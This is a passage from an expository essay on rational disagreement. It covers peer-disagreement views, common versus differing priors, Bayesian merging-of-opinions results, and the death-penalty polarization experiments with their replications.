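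On Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, what people should believe depends on both the original evidence and their peers' opinions. Even someone who has reasoned correctly should take other people's opinions into account. A mathematician who has found a correct proof should lose some confidence if one colleague after another studies it and declares it unsound, because she can't be certain that she, not they, judged it correctly. If one peer says 20% and the other says 80%, and the evidence supports 20%, the reasonable probability is somewhere between 20% and 50%. Kelly thinks there is no general rule for how much each kind of evidence counts. The original evidence matters more when there is a lot of it, and opinions matter more when many peers have reached them independently.

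Christensen replies that splitting the difference is the right response to only one piece of evidence, the peer's opinion. It doesn't repair earlier mistakes, so a defender of equal weight can still call the 80% compromise irrational. He also thinks it is roughly right for the person who correctly said 20% to move to 50%, because her peer's opinion can serve as a check on her reasoning in a way that her own can't.

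Kelly's view is hard to apply during a dispute. Both people think they have read the evidence correctly, so both will be tempted to move less than halfway toward the other's position. But Kelly's view explains why they should go back over the evidence together instead of only exchanging numbers.

### Judging the other person independently

To apply either view, people have to decide who counts as a peer. Christensen proposes a principle called Independence, which says that people should judge how reliable someone else's opinion is without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed question. Otherwise novices could dismiss a whole field of experts by saying that their own view is true and so the experts must be wrong.

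Independence doesn't require people to take every answer seriously. If the friend had said that each share was $450, more than the whole bill, the other diner could reasonably stay at $43. According to Christensen, this is because checking that a share is smaller than the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has probably not made that check. The diner can see this without assuming that $43 is correct, so rejecting the friend's answer doesn't depend on the disputed reasoning.

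Being very confident doesn't by itself justify dismissing a peer. Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets. Players find out whether they have won by adding three six-digit numbers printed on their ticket. Someone does the sum for a friend's ticket, sees that the total isn't a winning number and is more than 99.9999% sure that the ticket lost. The friend then does the same sum and announces that it won. Since both added in their heads and are equally good at it, the first person should become far less sure.

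### Abortion and other linked disputes

The restaurant case is a poor guide to disputes between people with different priors. The diners' answers differ because someone made an arithmetic mistake, which they could find with a calculator. But Ruth and Tom can arrive at 95% and 2% without either making a mistake. If Ruth knows that Tom started at 0.1% and agrees with him about the strength of the evidence, she could have predicted his 2%, so hearing it gives her no new reason to suspect a mistake. Any reason for her to change her estimate must come from his prior. And when a claim is hard to test, they may have no track record to show whose priors are better.

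Christensen argues that people who weigh evidence differently can still have reason to change their minds when they disagree. Two doctors examine the same patient and consider the same two diagnoses. One gives the simpler diagnosis a 65% probability, and the other gives 65% to the one that fits the data slightly better. The treatment for the simpler diagnosis is excruciatingly painful. The first doctor can hardly say that his colleague's opinion is just as well supported as his own and order the painful treatment anyway. He should either think that she weighs evidence less well than he does or move his estimate closer to hers.

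Elga accepts that in many moral and political disputes, people will think the other side has worse judgment. For example, two friends from opposite ends of politics may disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics, and each thinks the other is wrong about most of these questions. So even if they set aside their reasoning about abortion itself, neither expects the other to be right about it. They may respect each other's intelligence, but they are not peers on this question in Elga's sense, so the equal weight view doesn't require them to adopt a view midway between their own.

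One could object that the friends should treat the whole cluster of questions as one dispute and set aside their reasoning about all of it. Elga replies that this would remove so much of each friend's moral outlook that there would be no fact about what they thought of each other's judgement. His reply keeps the equal weight view from requiring agnosticism about everything controversial, but it also means the view gives no guidance in the disputes where people most need it. Kelly is less worried about such agnosticism, because he finds it plausible that most people are too confident of their controversial opinions.

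Elga's point is still useful for people who disagree less deeply. If the friends agreed about souls, infants and rights and differed only about abortion and a few related questions, they might well count as peers, and each should then give the other's opinion significant weight. So it helps to find out how far a disagreement extends before deciding how much it should change your mind.

Philosophers also disagree about the equal weight view itself. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* points out that some of the view's opponents seem to be peers of its defenders, so by their own standard the defenders should be less sure of it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, answers that people should compromise on many matters but not on how to respond to disagreement. Christensen admitted in an interview with 3:16 AM that he was slightly more confident of his own view than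 it implies he should be.

### Must rational people share a prior?

If only one prior were rational, Ruth or Tom would have made a mistake before seeing any evidence. Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational opinion about a claim, while permissivism allows that it can sometimes support several. Kelly notes that in Bayesian terms, uniqueness means there is a single rational prior, which even most strict Bayesians don't accept.

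Roger White argued against permissivism in 2005, although he did not endorse uniqueness. One of his arguments is that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. Suppose the evidence at a trial allows a juror to rationally believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She could then get a rational belief by taking a pill that produced one of the two at random, so it is unclear why she should weigh the evidence.

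Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) defends a version of permissivism in which people have different epistemic standards, or ways of getting from evidence to belief. Each person thinks their own standards tend to lead to true beliefs. This gives the juror a reason to refuse the pill, because by her own standards it could easily leave her with a false belief. Her standards aren't arbitrary from her point of view just because someone else could rationally use different ones.

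Schoenfield's positive case starts from examples such as palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. A defender of uniqueness can say that no two people have quite the same evidence, since their lives have differed. Schoenfield answers that palaeontologists get their relevant evidence from books and papers they can all read, and that knowing the layout of Ohio's grocery stores doesn't help anyone date an extinction. She also finds it implausible that reason alone could require someone to see an exact number of black ravens, such as 28, before believing that all ravens are black. The raven objection has less force against a looser form of uniqueness that Christensen describes, in which the one rational response to the evidence can be a range of probabilities.

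Neither side has settled the matter. Uniqueness implies that at least one side in every philosophical dispute over shared evidence has responded less than rationally, an uncomfortable consequence that Walker (2022) points out in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*. Permissivism avoids this, but it offers little help to people trying to persuade each other, because it lets Ruth keep her prior without giving Tom any reason to adopt it.

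Economists have had a similar argument. Morris (1995) asked why they accept that people differ in their utilities, or how much they value different outcomes, but usually assume that everyone has the same prior. Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty derives both utilities and probabilities separately for each person. Aumann held that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. Faruk Gul criticised this position in 1998, and Aumann replied in the same issue of *Econometrica*.

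Part of the difficulty is that "prior" means different things in different models. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, explain that in some models it is what people believed before they received their private information. In others there was no such time, and the prior is what they would believe if they knew almost nothing. They also describe a problem with each extreme position on which priors are rational. If no differences between priors are rational, a great many ordinary people are irrational, but if every prior is rational, then so is almost any belief, because evidence rarely settles a question with certainty.

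### Hanson's argument from origins

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) approaches the question by asking how people came to have their priors. He mentions someone who is convinced that fleas sing, then learns that experimenters caused this belief by altering her brain. It would seem irrational for her to keep it. Hanson asks whether it is any more rational to keep a prior that came from a random mix of genes.

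Standard models can't express this question, because everyone in them already knows everyone's prior. Hanson therefore adds a pre-prior, which represents what a person would believe before finding out which priors they and others had received. He then requires the two to fit together:

q(E | everyone's priors) = p(E)

Here q is one person's pre-prior, p is the prior that the same person received, and E is any event. If a person updates their pre-prior on which priors everybody received, the result should be their actual prior. Hanson calls this condition pre-rationality. He doesn't assume that different people have the same pre-prior.

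Suppose two astronomers have the same data, but one has a prior of 80% that the universe is infinite and the other has a prior of 30%. The first astronomer considers two possibilities:

- He received the 80% prior and his colleague received the 30% prior. By pre-rationality, his pre-prior must then give an infinite universe a probability of 80%.
- They received each other's priors. His pre-prior must then give an infinite universe a probability of 30%.

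So he must believe that an infinite universe is more likely if he received the 80% prior than if his colleague did. If he thinks swapping their priors would have made no difference to the size of the universe, the two probabilities have to be equal, but they are 80% and 30%. He can't consistently hold both his prior and the belief that the process favoured neither of them.

He must also believe that once he knows his own prior, he can learn nothing more about the universe from his colleague's. Ordinary science gives little support for treating his own prior as special in this way. If there were a gene for optimism, siblings would inherit it by chance, and neither would be more likely to get it in a world where optimism was justified. Similarly, Hanson sees little reason to think that some children are better than others at picking up whichever cultural attitudes happen to be true.

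Few scholars seem to have taken up the argument. Twelve years after the paper was published, Hanson counted 17 citations in a blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes the argument as interesting but not clearly right. There are at least three reasons to doubt it.

Pre-rationality only requires consistency. The astronomer can satisfy it by changing his prior, or by deciding that the process that gave him his prior did favour him. A believer who thinks that God revealed the truth to her community has a consistent account of why her prior is better than an outsider's. Hanson can say that science doesn't support this account, but she may judge the science by the prior in dispute.

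Another objection is that people learn about genes and upbringing only after they have a prior, so it is odd to imagine them using this knowledge beforehand. Hanson answers that the results still hold if the pre-prior takes such background information into account. That addresses the mathematical problem, but people still have to use their existing beliefs to decide which account of their origins is correct.

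The argument also doesn't identify which prior people should share. Suppose Ruth and Tom agree that nothing favoured her 50% over his 0.1%, and decide to meet in the middle. They could easily disagree about which middle to use. The average of their probabilities is about 25%, but the midpoint on the log-odds scale is about 3%. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, the first choice gives 87% and the second gives 39%.

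Schoenfield disagrees with Hanson more directly. She writes about religious friends who were troubled that they would have believed something else if they had grown up elsewhere. She argues that if their evidence permitted more than one rational opinion, learning this need not make them much less confident. Under her permissivism, people may rely on their own standards, while Hanson asks why they think the process that gave them those standards was a good one. Their disagreement depends on whether people may use their own standards to answer him. Independence raises the same question about the reasoning behind a single belief.

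### Are disagreements honest?

Cowen and Hanson use these ideas to reach a harsher conclusion, that most disagreements are dishonest. They mean that people break the standards of rationality they apply to others. They grant that most people sincerely believe what they say.

Given the agreement theorems, Cowen and Hanson look for a difference in priors that would explain why people disagree all the time. They suggest a self-favouring prior, which makes each person think, without evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field. This kind of belief, combined with chance influences on what people think, could produce endless disagreements. Yet people readily criticise the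 same kind of bias in a boss, a judge or a rival.

Cowen and Hanson also estimate how rare the exceptions must be. If one person in 10,000 were an honest truth-seeker without a self-favouring prior, and two billion people each had 100 long conversations with random others, about 1,000 pairs of such people should have found each other and stopped having self-favouring disagreements. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, apart from cult-like or fan-like relationships. They conclude that nobody, including themselves, has much reason to believe they are an exception.

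The weakest step is inferring self-favouring priors from disagreement. Lederman's examples show that people can disagree openly without having different priors. Elga explains the abortion dispute without assuming that either friend believes they have better judgement in general. Each distrusts the other's judgement because of the other's answers to particular related questions. The surveys show that people overrate themselves, but not that this causes most disagreements. Cowen and Hanson call their conclusion tentative and accept that some of the facts they rely on may be wrong. Their word "dishonest" is also misleading, because what they describe is closer to self-deception.

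### Explaining where a prior came from

Even if Hanson hasn't proved that rational people must share a prior, his argument gives people with different priors something to discuss. Ruth can ask Tom why he started at 0.1%. He might say that he has followed 1,000 similar claims and only one turned out to be true. Ruth may not have had that evidence. She can check his count and ask whether the claims were similar. If both hold up, she has a good reason to lower her prior.

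Tom might instead realise that he absorbed his scepticism from his teachers, and that they would have taught it whether or not claims of this kind were usually true. He then has a reason to hold his prior less firmly, unless he can find other support for it. Ruth also has to ask where her 50% came from. If she chose it only because she had no idea what to think, Tom's record of 1,000 claims is a better starting point.

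## Two people with different priors see the same data

People who can't agree on which priors are reasonable might still hope that enough evidence will make the question stop mattering. Ruth and Tom came within a percentage point of each other after four strong, independent pieces of evidence. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about this kind of convergence.

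### The merging theorem

Suppose two people watch the same endless stream of data, such as the tosses of one coin. Each starts with a probability for every possible sequence and updates by Bayes' rule. If neither gives a probability of zero to anything the other thinks possible, both can be certain that their predictions about the rest of the stream will get closer until the difference is negligible. Statisticians call this result the merging of opinions. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes the people it applies to as rational and "not too opinionated".

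The theorem uses a strict standard of closeness. As the two people see more data, the largest difference between their probabilities across all events must shrink to zero. These events include the next toss and anything about the whole future.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* has an example with a sceptic and an optimist. The sceptic starts out like someone who thought every bias of the coin equally likely and then saw seven tails in a row, and the optimist like someone who saw seven heads instead. The sceptic puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 11%, and the optimist puts it at 89%. In a simulation with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their estimates were 63.5% and 64.7% after 600 tosses. But the two still differed by 23 percentage points on the probability that the long-run share of heads would be above about 64%. That gap shrinks in inverse proportion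 to the square root of the number of tosses, so reducing it to one point would take about 340,000 tosses.

The proof tracks the ratio of the probabilities that the two people gave to the data so far. From one person's point of view, this ratio is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. A martingale that can't fall below zero must eventually settle, and under the theorem's condition this one settles at a value that is neither zero nor infinite. New data then barely change the ratio, so the two people must be making nearly the same predictions. In the coin example, the ratio settles at about 76 in the optimist's favour, because the optimist predicted the early tosses much better and the two predict later tosses equally well.

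The condition about zero probabilities is easy to break without noticing. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads exactly 30% of the time, and another is certain that the figure is 70%. Both think every finite run of heads and tails is possible, so no toss will prove either of them wrong. But each gives the other's figure zero probability, so no amount of data will bring them closer together.

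The theorem's main problem for hard-to-test claims is that it puts no limit on how long agreement can take and assumes data that the two people don't have. It also has a limitation that would remain however much data they had.

### Agreement about the data but not the claim

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about predicting the data, but people usually argue about what the data are evidence for, such as whether a policy works or a defendant is guilty. Leonard Savage covered that case in 1954 for people who know how the data depend on the truth. If the data are informative and nobody's prior rules out the truth, they will all learn it and so agree. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) asked what happens when people are slightly unsure how the data depend on the truth.

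In a simplified example, an agency uses fresh data each month to give a yes-or-no verdict on the same claim. If its method is sound, each verdict has a 70% chance of being correct. There is a 5% chance that the method is faulty, and then each verdict has only a 30% chance of being correct. A believer starts out 90% confident that the claim is true, a doubter starts out 10% confident, and both accept these figures for the agency. Over the years, 70% of the verdicts are "yes".

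This could have happened because the claim is true and the method is sound, or because the claim is false and the method is faulty. The verdicts fit both explanations equally well, so more verdicts can't help anyone choose between them. The likelihood ratio can never exceed 95/5, or 19.

| Verdicts | Likelihood ratio if both were certain of the 70% | Likelihood ratio with the 5% doubt | Believer | Doubter |
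|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 30 | 12 | 99% | 56% |
| 20 | 879 | 18.6 | 99% | 67% |
| 100 | Over 500 trillion | 19 | 99% | 68% |

The believer and the doubter will stay near 99% and 68% forever. Their opinions have merged in Blackwell and Dubins's sense, because both expect 70% of future verdicts to be "yes", but they disagree about why. The doubter now thinks there is a 32% chance that the agency's method is faulty, up from 5%, while the believer puts it below 1%. If one of them had started out thinking the method was probably faulty, the same verdicts would have moved their opinions in opposite directions.

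More verdicts from the agency are useless at this point, but the two people could check its record on claims whose truth is now known. If that reduced their doubt about the method from 5% to 0.1%, the limit on the likelihood ratio would rise from 19 to 999, and the doubter would move to 99%.

Acemoglu and colleagues think people are sensible to leave room for doubt about a source. Someone who was certain of the 70% would reason badly if the agency behaved unexpectedly. If 55% of a very long run of verdicts were "yes", this person would become ever more certain that the claim was true, and would go on predicting "yes" 70% of the time. Similarly, if inspectors find radioactive residue at three sites in a country, it looks like proof of a secret weapons programme, but if they find it everywhere, they should start to suspect their instruments.

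### How small doubts can keep people apart

In the agency example, a smaller doubt about how to read the evidence leaves a smaller disagreement. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that this isn't true in general. No matter how the data depend on the truth, there is some way of adding a vanishingly small doubt that leaves both people nearly certain they will end up far apart.

Suppose one person is almost sure that a source's accuracy is extremely close to 70%, and another is almost sure that it is extremely close to 71%. Each allows a one-in-a-million chance that the source's answers have nothing to do with the truth. If 70% of an enormous number of answers are "yes", the first person concludes that the claim is true. The second thought a working source was very unlikely to produce that result, so she decides that the source is worthless and goes back to her prior.

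Before any data arrive, each person is almost certain that they will learn the truth and that the other person won't. Two people who both start at 50% would expect to end up 50 percentage points apart.

They would not notice the problem for a long time, because a small sample can't distinguish 70% from 71%. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that if the doubts are small enough, people with such beliefs come close to agreement and stay there for an arbitrarily long time before they diverge. In an example with priors of 67% and 33%, the expected gap starts at 34 points, shrinks at first, and eventually grows to 56.

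Expecting the other person to learn nothing from the data can also change what people do. In another example, a buyer thinks an asset has a two-thirds chance of paying $1, and the seller thinks it has a one-third chance. If both were sure how to read the coming news, the buyer would buy immediately for 33 cents and expect to gain 33 cents. But if he expects the news to convince him and not change her mind, he does better to wait. He can then buy only if the news is good, still for 33 cents, which raises his expected gain to 44 cents.

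These results show that small doubts about a source can keep people apart, but they don't show that people's actual doubts do. Much depends on how quickly someone's probabilities for the source's accuracy fall with distance from their best guess. If they fall like a bell curve, a small enough doubt leaves only a small disagreement. If they have a fat tail, meaning that large errors remain fairly plausible, people can stay apart however small the doubt is. For example, two people might both start at 50%, with one guessing that a source is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. If the tail shrinks only with the square of the distance, each expects to end about 20 points from the other. With best guesses of 75% and 70%, each expects a gap of about one point.

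Fat tails arise naturally when people are unsure how well they have estimated a source's reliability. This uncertainty is common in real disputes, so the concern is serious when two people have clearly different opinions of a source. When they nearly agree about the source, the dramatic cases depend on rather contrived beliefs.

### Each side expects the other to move

People who agree on what evidence means can't predict which way new evidence will move their own estimates, but they can predict which way, on average, it will move those of someone with a different prior. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) proved that each person should expect new information to bring the other's estimate closer to their own prior, and more informative evidence to bring it closer still.

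Suppose Anne gives a claim 80% and Bob gives it 20%. They know each other's priors, and both accept that a test gives the correct answer 75% of the time, so its likelihood ratio is 3. If the test says yes, Bob will go up to 43%. If it says no, he will go down to 8%. Anne and Bob agree on both of these figures, but not on how likely each result is:

- Anne thinks the chance of a yes is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65%. So she expects Bob to end at 0.65 × 43% + 0.35 × 8%, or about 31%.
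- Bob thinks the chance of a yes is only 35%. His own calculation gives 0.35 × 43% + 0.65 × 8%, or 20%, which is where he started.

Bob likewise expects Anne to come down to about 69%, while she expects to stay at 80%. If they commission the test together, each can expect the other to move partway toward their own view.

The strength of the test makes a large difference to what Anne should expect:

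| Accuracy of the test | Where Anne should expect Bob to end, on average |
|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 20% |
| 65% | 24% |
| 75% | 31% |
| 90% | 52% |
| 100% | 80% |

A perfect test would move Bob to either 0% or 100%, not to the 80% in the last row. Anne thinks there is an 80% chance that he would end at 100%.

Kartik and colleagues also showed that both people should expect the gap between them to shrink. Anne and Bob begin 60 points apart and will be about 49 points apart whichever way the test comes out. The theorem is about the average over all possible results, so a single result can still widen the gap, as it did for Ruth and Tom, who went from 50 points apart to 93 after one piece of evidence. Suppose their evidence came from a test that was equally reliable in both directions. Beforehand, Ruth would have expected the gap to shrink to 49 points, and Tom would have expected it to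 shrink to 9. Tom would have given the result they got a chance of about 5%.

The theorem requires the two people to agree about how reliable the evidence is. Without that agreement, they may be in the position Acemoglu and colleagues described, where each expects the other to learn nothing. For a claim that is simply true or false, the theorem has no other conditions. For a quantity with many possible values, such as next year's inflation, it also requires that higher readings always favour higher values, and that one person's prior leans consistently higher than the other's.

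### What people actually expect

*How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026) tested these predictions on about 600 Americans recruited online in 2024. It used 12 factual statements, such as that rhino horn is made of the same protein as hair and nails, or that the United States spent more than 10% of its 2023 federal budget on foreign aid. Participants gave their own probabilities, so their disagreements were real. They then received hints that they knew to be right either 65% or 90% of the time.

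The study had three groups of about 200 participants. The first group only updated their own beliefs. The second saw the prior of someone in the first group and the hint that person had received, and predicted the person's new estimate. The third saw a prior and the accuracy of the hints, but not the hints themselves, and predicted the average new estimate of several people who had started from that prior. This is the calculation Anne makes about Bob. One participant in five could win $10, with better chances for more accurate answers.

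When participants had nearly the same prior as the people they were predicting, they expected almost no change on average, as Bayes' rule requires. The only exception was with the 90% hints, where they expected a shift of about five points. When the priors differed, participants expected the others to move towards them, as Kartik and colleagues' theorem implies.

But participants thought the quality of the hints hardly mattered. They expected the 65% hints to close the gap by about 12 points and the 90% hints by about 17. A Bayesian Anne at 80% would expect Bob to move 4 points towards her with the weaker hints and 32 with the stronger. The priors in the experiment varied, so this comparison is rough, but participants seem to have expected too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. Better hints made a clear difference to their expectations only when the priors were more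 than 40 points apart. For the three politically sensitive statements, participants expected no extra movement from better hints.

Agranov and Detkova traced most of this to how participants thought others would respond to a given hint. They estimated the weights people gave to their prior and to new evidence on the log-odds scale, where a Bayesian gives each a weight of 1. Participants gave their prior a weight of 0.55 and the evidence 0.46, but predicted that others would use weights of 0.31 and 0.43. If someone is 80% sure a statement is true and gets a "true" hint that is 90% reliable, Bayes' rule puts them at 97%, the actual weights at about 85%, and the predicted weights at about 80%, which is almost no change. Participants were right that other people underreact to strong evidence, but they overestimated how much.

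When a hint contradicted people who had said 0 or 100%, their confidence in their original answer fell to 63% on average. The participants making predictions expected changes of this kind. Someone who says "100%" may not have completely ruled out the alternative, so the merging theorem could still apply to them.

Real disputes are probably harder than this experiment, because the experimenters had settled how reliable the hints were. Even so, the results suggest one reason people give up on persuading each other. If Anne thinks a careful study would move Bob no more than a rumour would, she has little reason to look for the study or show it to him.

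### What a bare estimate conveys

People often haven't seen the same evidence and know only each other's conclusions. As with Ruth's 95%, how much evidence an estimate reflects depends on where the speaker started. An estimate of 80% implies a likelihood ratio of 4 if the speaker started at 50%, and 16 if they started at 20%. If they started at 80%, the ratio is 1, which means they saw no net evidence either way. Depending on which of these speakers he is listening to, Tom should move from 0.1% to 0.4%, move to 1.6%, or stay where he is.

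Sethi and Yildiz (2012), in *Public Disagreement*, studied people who face this problem because they don't know each other's priors. In their model, each person announces an estimate of an unknown quantity, which is a weighted average of their prior estimate and some private evidence. If everyone knows everyone else's prior, listeners can subtract it and recover the evidence. One round of announcements then shares all the evidence, and any remaining gap comes from the priors. When each person's evidence carries as much weight as their prior, two people end up a third as far apart as their priors were.

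If the priors are hidden, listeners give each estimate less weight, because it may reflect the speaker's prior more than the evidence. When the priors are also unrelated, further discussion doesn't help, because the revised estimates depend only on numbers that everyone has already heard. By contrast, in the exchanges that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied, people who shared a prior could keep learning from repeated announcements.

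Hidden priors can make two people disagree even when they start with the same forecast, based on matching priors and data. Suppose Ines and Jack are forecasting economic growth. Ines comes from a school of economists whose priors are usually around 0%, and Jack from one whose priors are usually around 2%. But both have a prior of 1%, have seen data pointing to 1%, and announce a forecast of 1%. Ines assumes that Jack started near 2% and must have seen data showing weak growth, so she lowers her forecast to 0.8%. Jack assumes that Ines started near 0% and must have seen data showing strong growth, so he raises his to 1.2%. If either had mentioned their prior or their data, they would have avoided this misunderstanding.

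Sethi and Yildiz proved that knowing each other's priors reduces the expected disagreement between people whose priors come from different distributions, as Ines's and Jack's do. It doesn't reduce disagreement every time, since people may discover that their priors are very different. Hidden priors have the worst effect in large groups. If a fixed amount of information is spread among many people, each person's estimate depends almost entirely on their prior, and listeners can learn almost nothing from it. People end up about as far apart as if they had no information to share.

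In theory, people can overcome this problem when their priors are related, for instance because they draw on some of the same history. Jack can then infer from Ines's reaction to his forecast what she thought his prior was, and from that, her own prior. He can then work backwards to her evidence, and eventually everyone learns everyone else's prior and evidence. Sethi and Yildiz acknowledge that this takes far more statistical sophistication than when priors are known.

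Sethi and Yildiz had in mind disagreements between social groups, such as the one over O.J. Simpson's murder trial. Surveys they cite found that during jury selection, 54% of white respondents and 10% of black respondents thought Simpson was guilty or probably guilty. By the end of closing arguments, after months of publicly reported evidence, the figures were 70% and 12%. Days after the jury acquitted him, they were 63% and 15%. Hidden priors, as in the model, are one possible explanation for why the two groups stayed so far apart after hearing each other's verdicts, but the surveys can't show that hidden priors were responsible. Sethi and Yildiz suspect that people also processed the evidence selectively.

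A speaker has a similar difficulty when she doesn't know her listener's prior. In *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, Kosterina (2022) analysed a speaker who prepares for whichever prior would be worst for her, and found that she should hedge when choosing what evidence to produce.

### Listening to people one already understands

If it is hard to learn from someone whose prior is unknown, people have a reason to consult those they know well, even when others are better informed. Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, give the example of opinion polls. A reader may learn more from a pollster with a familiar bias than from one with a larger sample and an unknown bias. Similarly, a university deciding on a promotion may prefer a reference from a senior generalist who has written many to one from a young specialist whose standards nobody knows.

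In the model, people face a new question in each period. Everyone gets some private evidence, and everyone knows how good everyone else's evidence is. Each person then chooses one other person and hears that person's opinion. The noise in what they learn is

1/π + 1/(π²v)

where π is the precision of the other person's evidence and v is how precisely the listener knows that person's prior. Take a specialist with a precision of 2 whose prior is poorly known, with v at 0.25. The noise is 0.5 + 1, or 1.5. A generalist with half the precision but a perfectly known prior has a noise of only 1, so the generalist is the better choice.

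The formula doesn't include the distance between the listener's prior and the speaker's. Tom can learn as much from someone whose prior was 99% as from someone whose prior was 0.1%, as long as he knows what that prior was.

Listening to someone also reveals something about their prior, which makes their opinion more useful next time. So people get attached to those they have already consulted, and may eventually stop consulting anyone else. Well-informed listeners get attached faster, because they can guess what evidence the speaker had and so tell how much of the opinion came from the prior. After two people consult the same expert on the same question, one may therefore return to that expert for the next question while the other tries someone new.

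These small differences can grow into lasting patterns, even if everyone starts out alike. A few people may become opinion leaders whom the rest listen to on every question, even when somebody else knows more about it. The population may also split into groups whose members consult only one another, even though nobody in the model prefers to hear agreement. Each person chooses the opinions they can learn most from at the time, without considering what they might gain later by getting to know an unfamiliar source.

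The model leaves out people's ability to explain the evidence behind their opinions, as they can in real disputes. In the model, if people start with a good enough idea of one another's priors, they never get stuck consulting a few familiar sources, and in the long run each of them consults whoever is best informed about the question at hand.

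## The death-penalty studies: evidence that moves people apart

A famous experiment on the death penalty seemed to show that real people, unlike most of those in the last section's models, don't make good use of evidence. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave supporters and opponents the same two studies, one favouring each side. Afterwards, both groups said they held their original views more strongly. Psychologists call this belief polarization, and many have treated it as proof of irrationality. Later researchers have questioned whether it happens as often as the experiment suggests, and whether it is always irrational.

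### The 1979 experiment

The psychologists surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty with firm and consistent views. Each student read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates in 14 states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared ten pairs of neighbouring states where only one state in each pair had it. For every student, one study supported deterrence and the other contradicted it. The psychologists varied which method produced which result, so a general preference for one method could not explain why the two groups preferred different studies.

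Students first read a card that gave only a study's result, and rated how much their views had changed on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the study's methods, some criticisms and the researchers' reply. After rating how well done and how convincing the study was, and explaining why in writing, they again rated how much their views had changed. They then did the same for the other study. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reproduce the average ratings:

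| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done was the study supporting deterrence? | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done was the study against deterrence? | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing was the study supporting deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing was the study against deterrence? | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters murder | +1.4 | −1.8 |

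Lord and colleagues explained this as biased reasoning: people accept evidence for their own side at face value and look hard for flaws in evidence against it. The students' ratings fit this explanation. After seeing only a study's results, both groups reported moving towards its finding. They reported moving back towards their own side only after reading the methods and criticisms, which gave them reasons to dismiss the study they disliked.

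### Reported and measured changes

The students' own reports are weak evidence that their views changed. Someone who has just written a defence of her opinion may feel more certain of it even if it hasn't changed. Later researchers measured people's views before and after they read mixed evidence. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication using this method has found polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) did find polarization on capital punishment, but in the changes that people reported.

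Some people do become more extreme. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguishes between people who go from a moderate position to an extreme one and people who go from neutral to moderate. Only the first change is genuine polarization, and they found that it happened, but infrequently. The second may just mean that someone has worked out what they think.

Guess and Coppock found another problem with the original design, its lack of a comparison group. Every student read the same mixed pair of studies, so nobody could tell what they would have said after reading something else. When they repeated the experiment online in 2014 with 118 people, Guess and Coppock got similar results. Supporters said they had moved 2.6 points further in favour, and opponents 3.1 points further against.

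But these 118 people were only one of six randomly assigned groups. The others read different combinations, such as two studies supporting deterrence, two against it, or two with inconclusive results. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects the published number of participants to 686. People who read two studies supporting deterrence believed in it more afterward than people who read two against it, by about one point on a seven-point scale. The difference was nearly the same for supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty itself moved less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. Neither kind of study had a statistically significant effect on opponents' support.

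People can therefore call a study poor and still move towards its conclusion. They preferred research that agreed with them in both 1979 and 2014, but this doesn't mean that opposing research strengthens their views.

### The search for backlash

Backlash occurs when evidence for a claim makes someone believe it less. Guess and Coppock looked for it in two more experiments. In June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, they showed some of 2,122 Americans graphs from an invented study that linked strict gun laws to either less gun violence or more. The graphs had little effect on people's views about particular policies. But among people who favoured stricter laws, the graphs linking strict laws to more violence reduced support for them by 7 or 8 percentage points.

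The other experiment's videos, about the minimum wage, had larger effects. Compared with people who saw one video from each side, opponents of an increase who watched two videos in favour raised the minimum wage they wanted by about 60 cents an hour. Supporters who watched two videos against an increase lowered theirs by $1.70. Across all three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, and the exception was close to zero.

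These are averages, so they can't rule out backlash in a few individuals. Some studies have also found backlash. Guess and Coppock describe an experiment in which correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were already wary of vaccines less willing to get one, and the experimenters later replicated this result. But Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested 36 corrections of political falsehoods and found backlash against only one.

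People might react differently when an argument attacks something they care about deeply. *Confronting core issues* tested this by asking participants for their most important political positions and using GPT-3, an early large language model, to write arguments against those positions. Participants' views became more extreme only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. Someone trying to persuade therefore has good reason to avoid insults, but little reason to withhold unwelcome evidence for fear of making the other person's views more extreme.

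### Trust in the source

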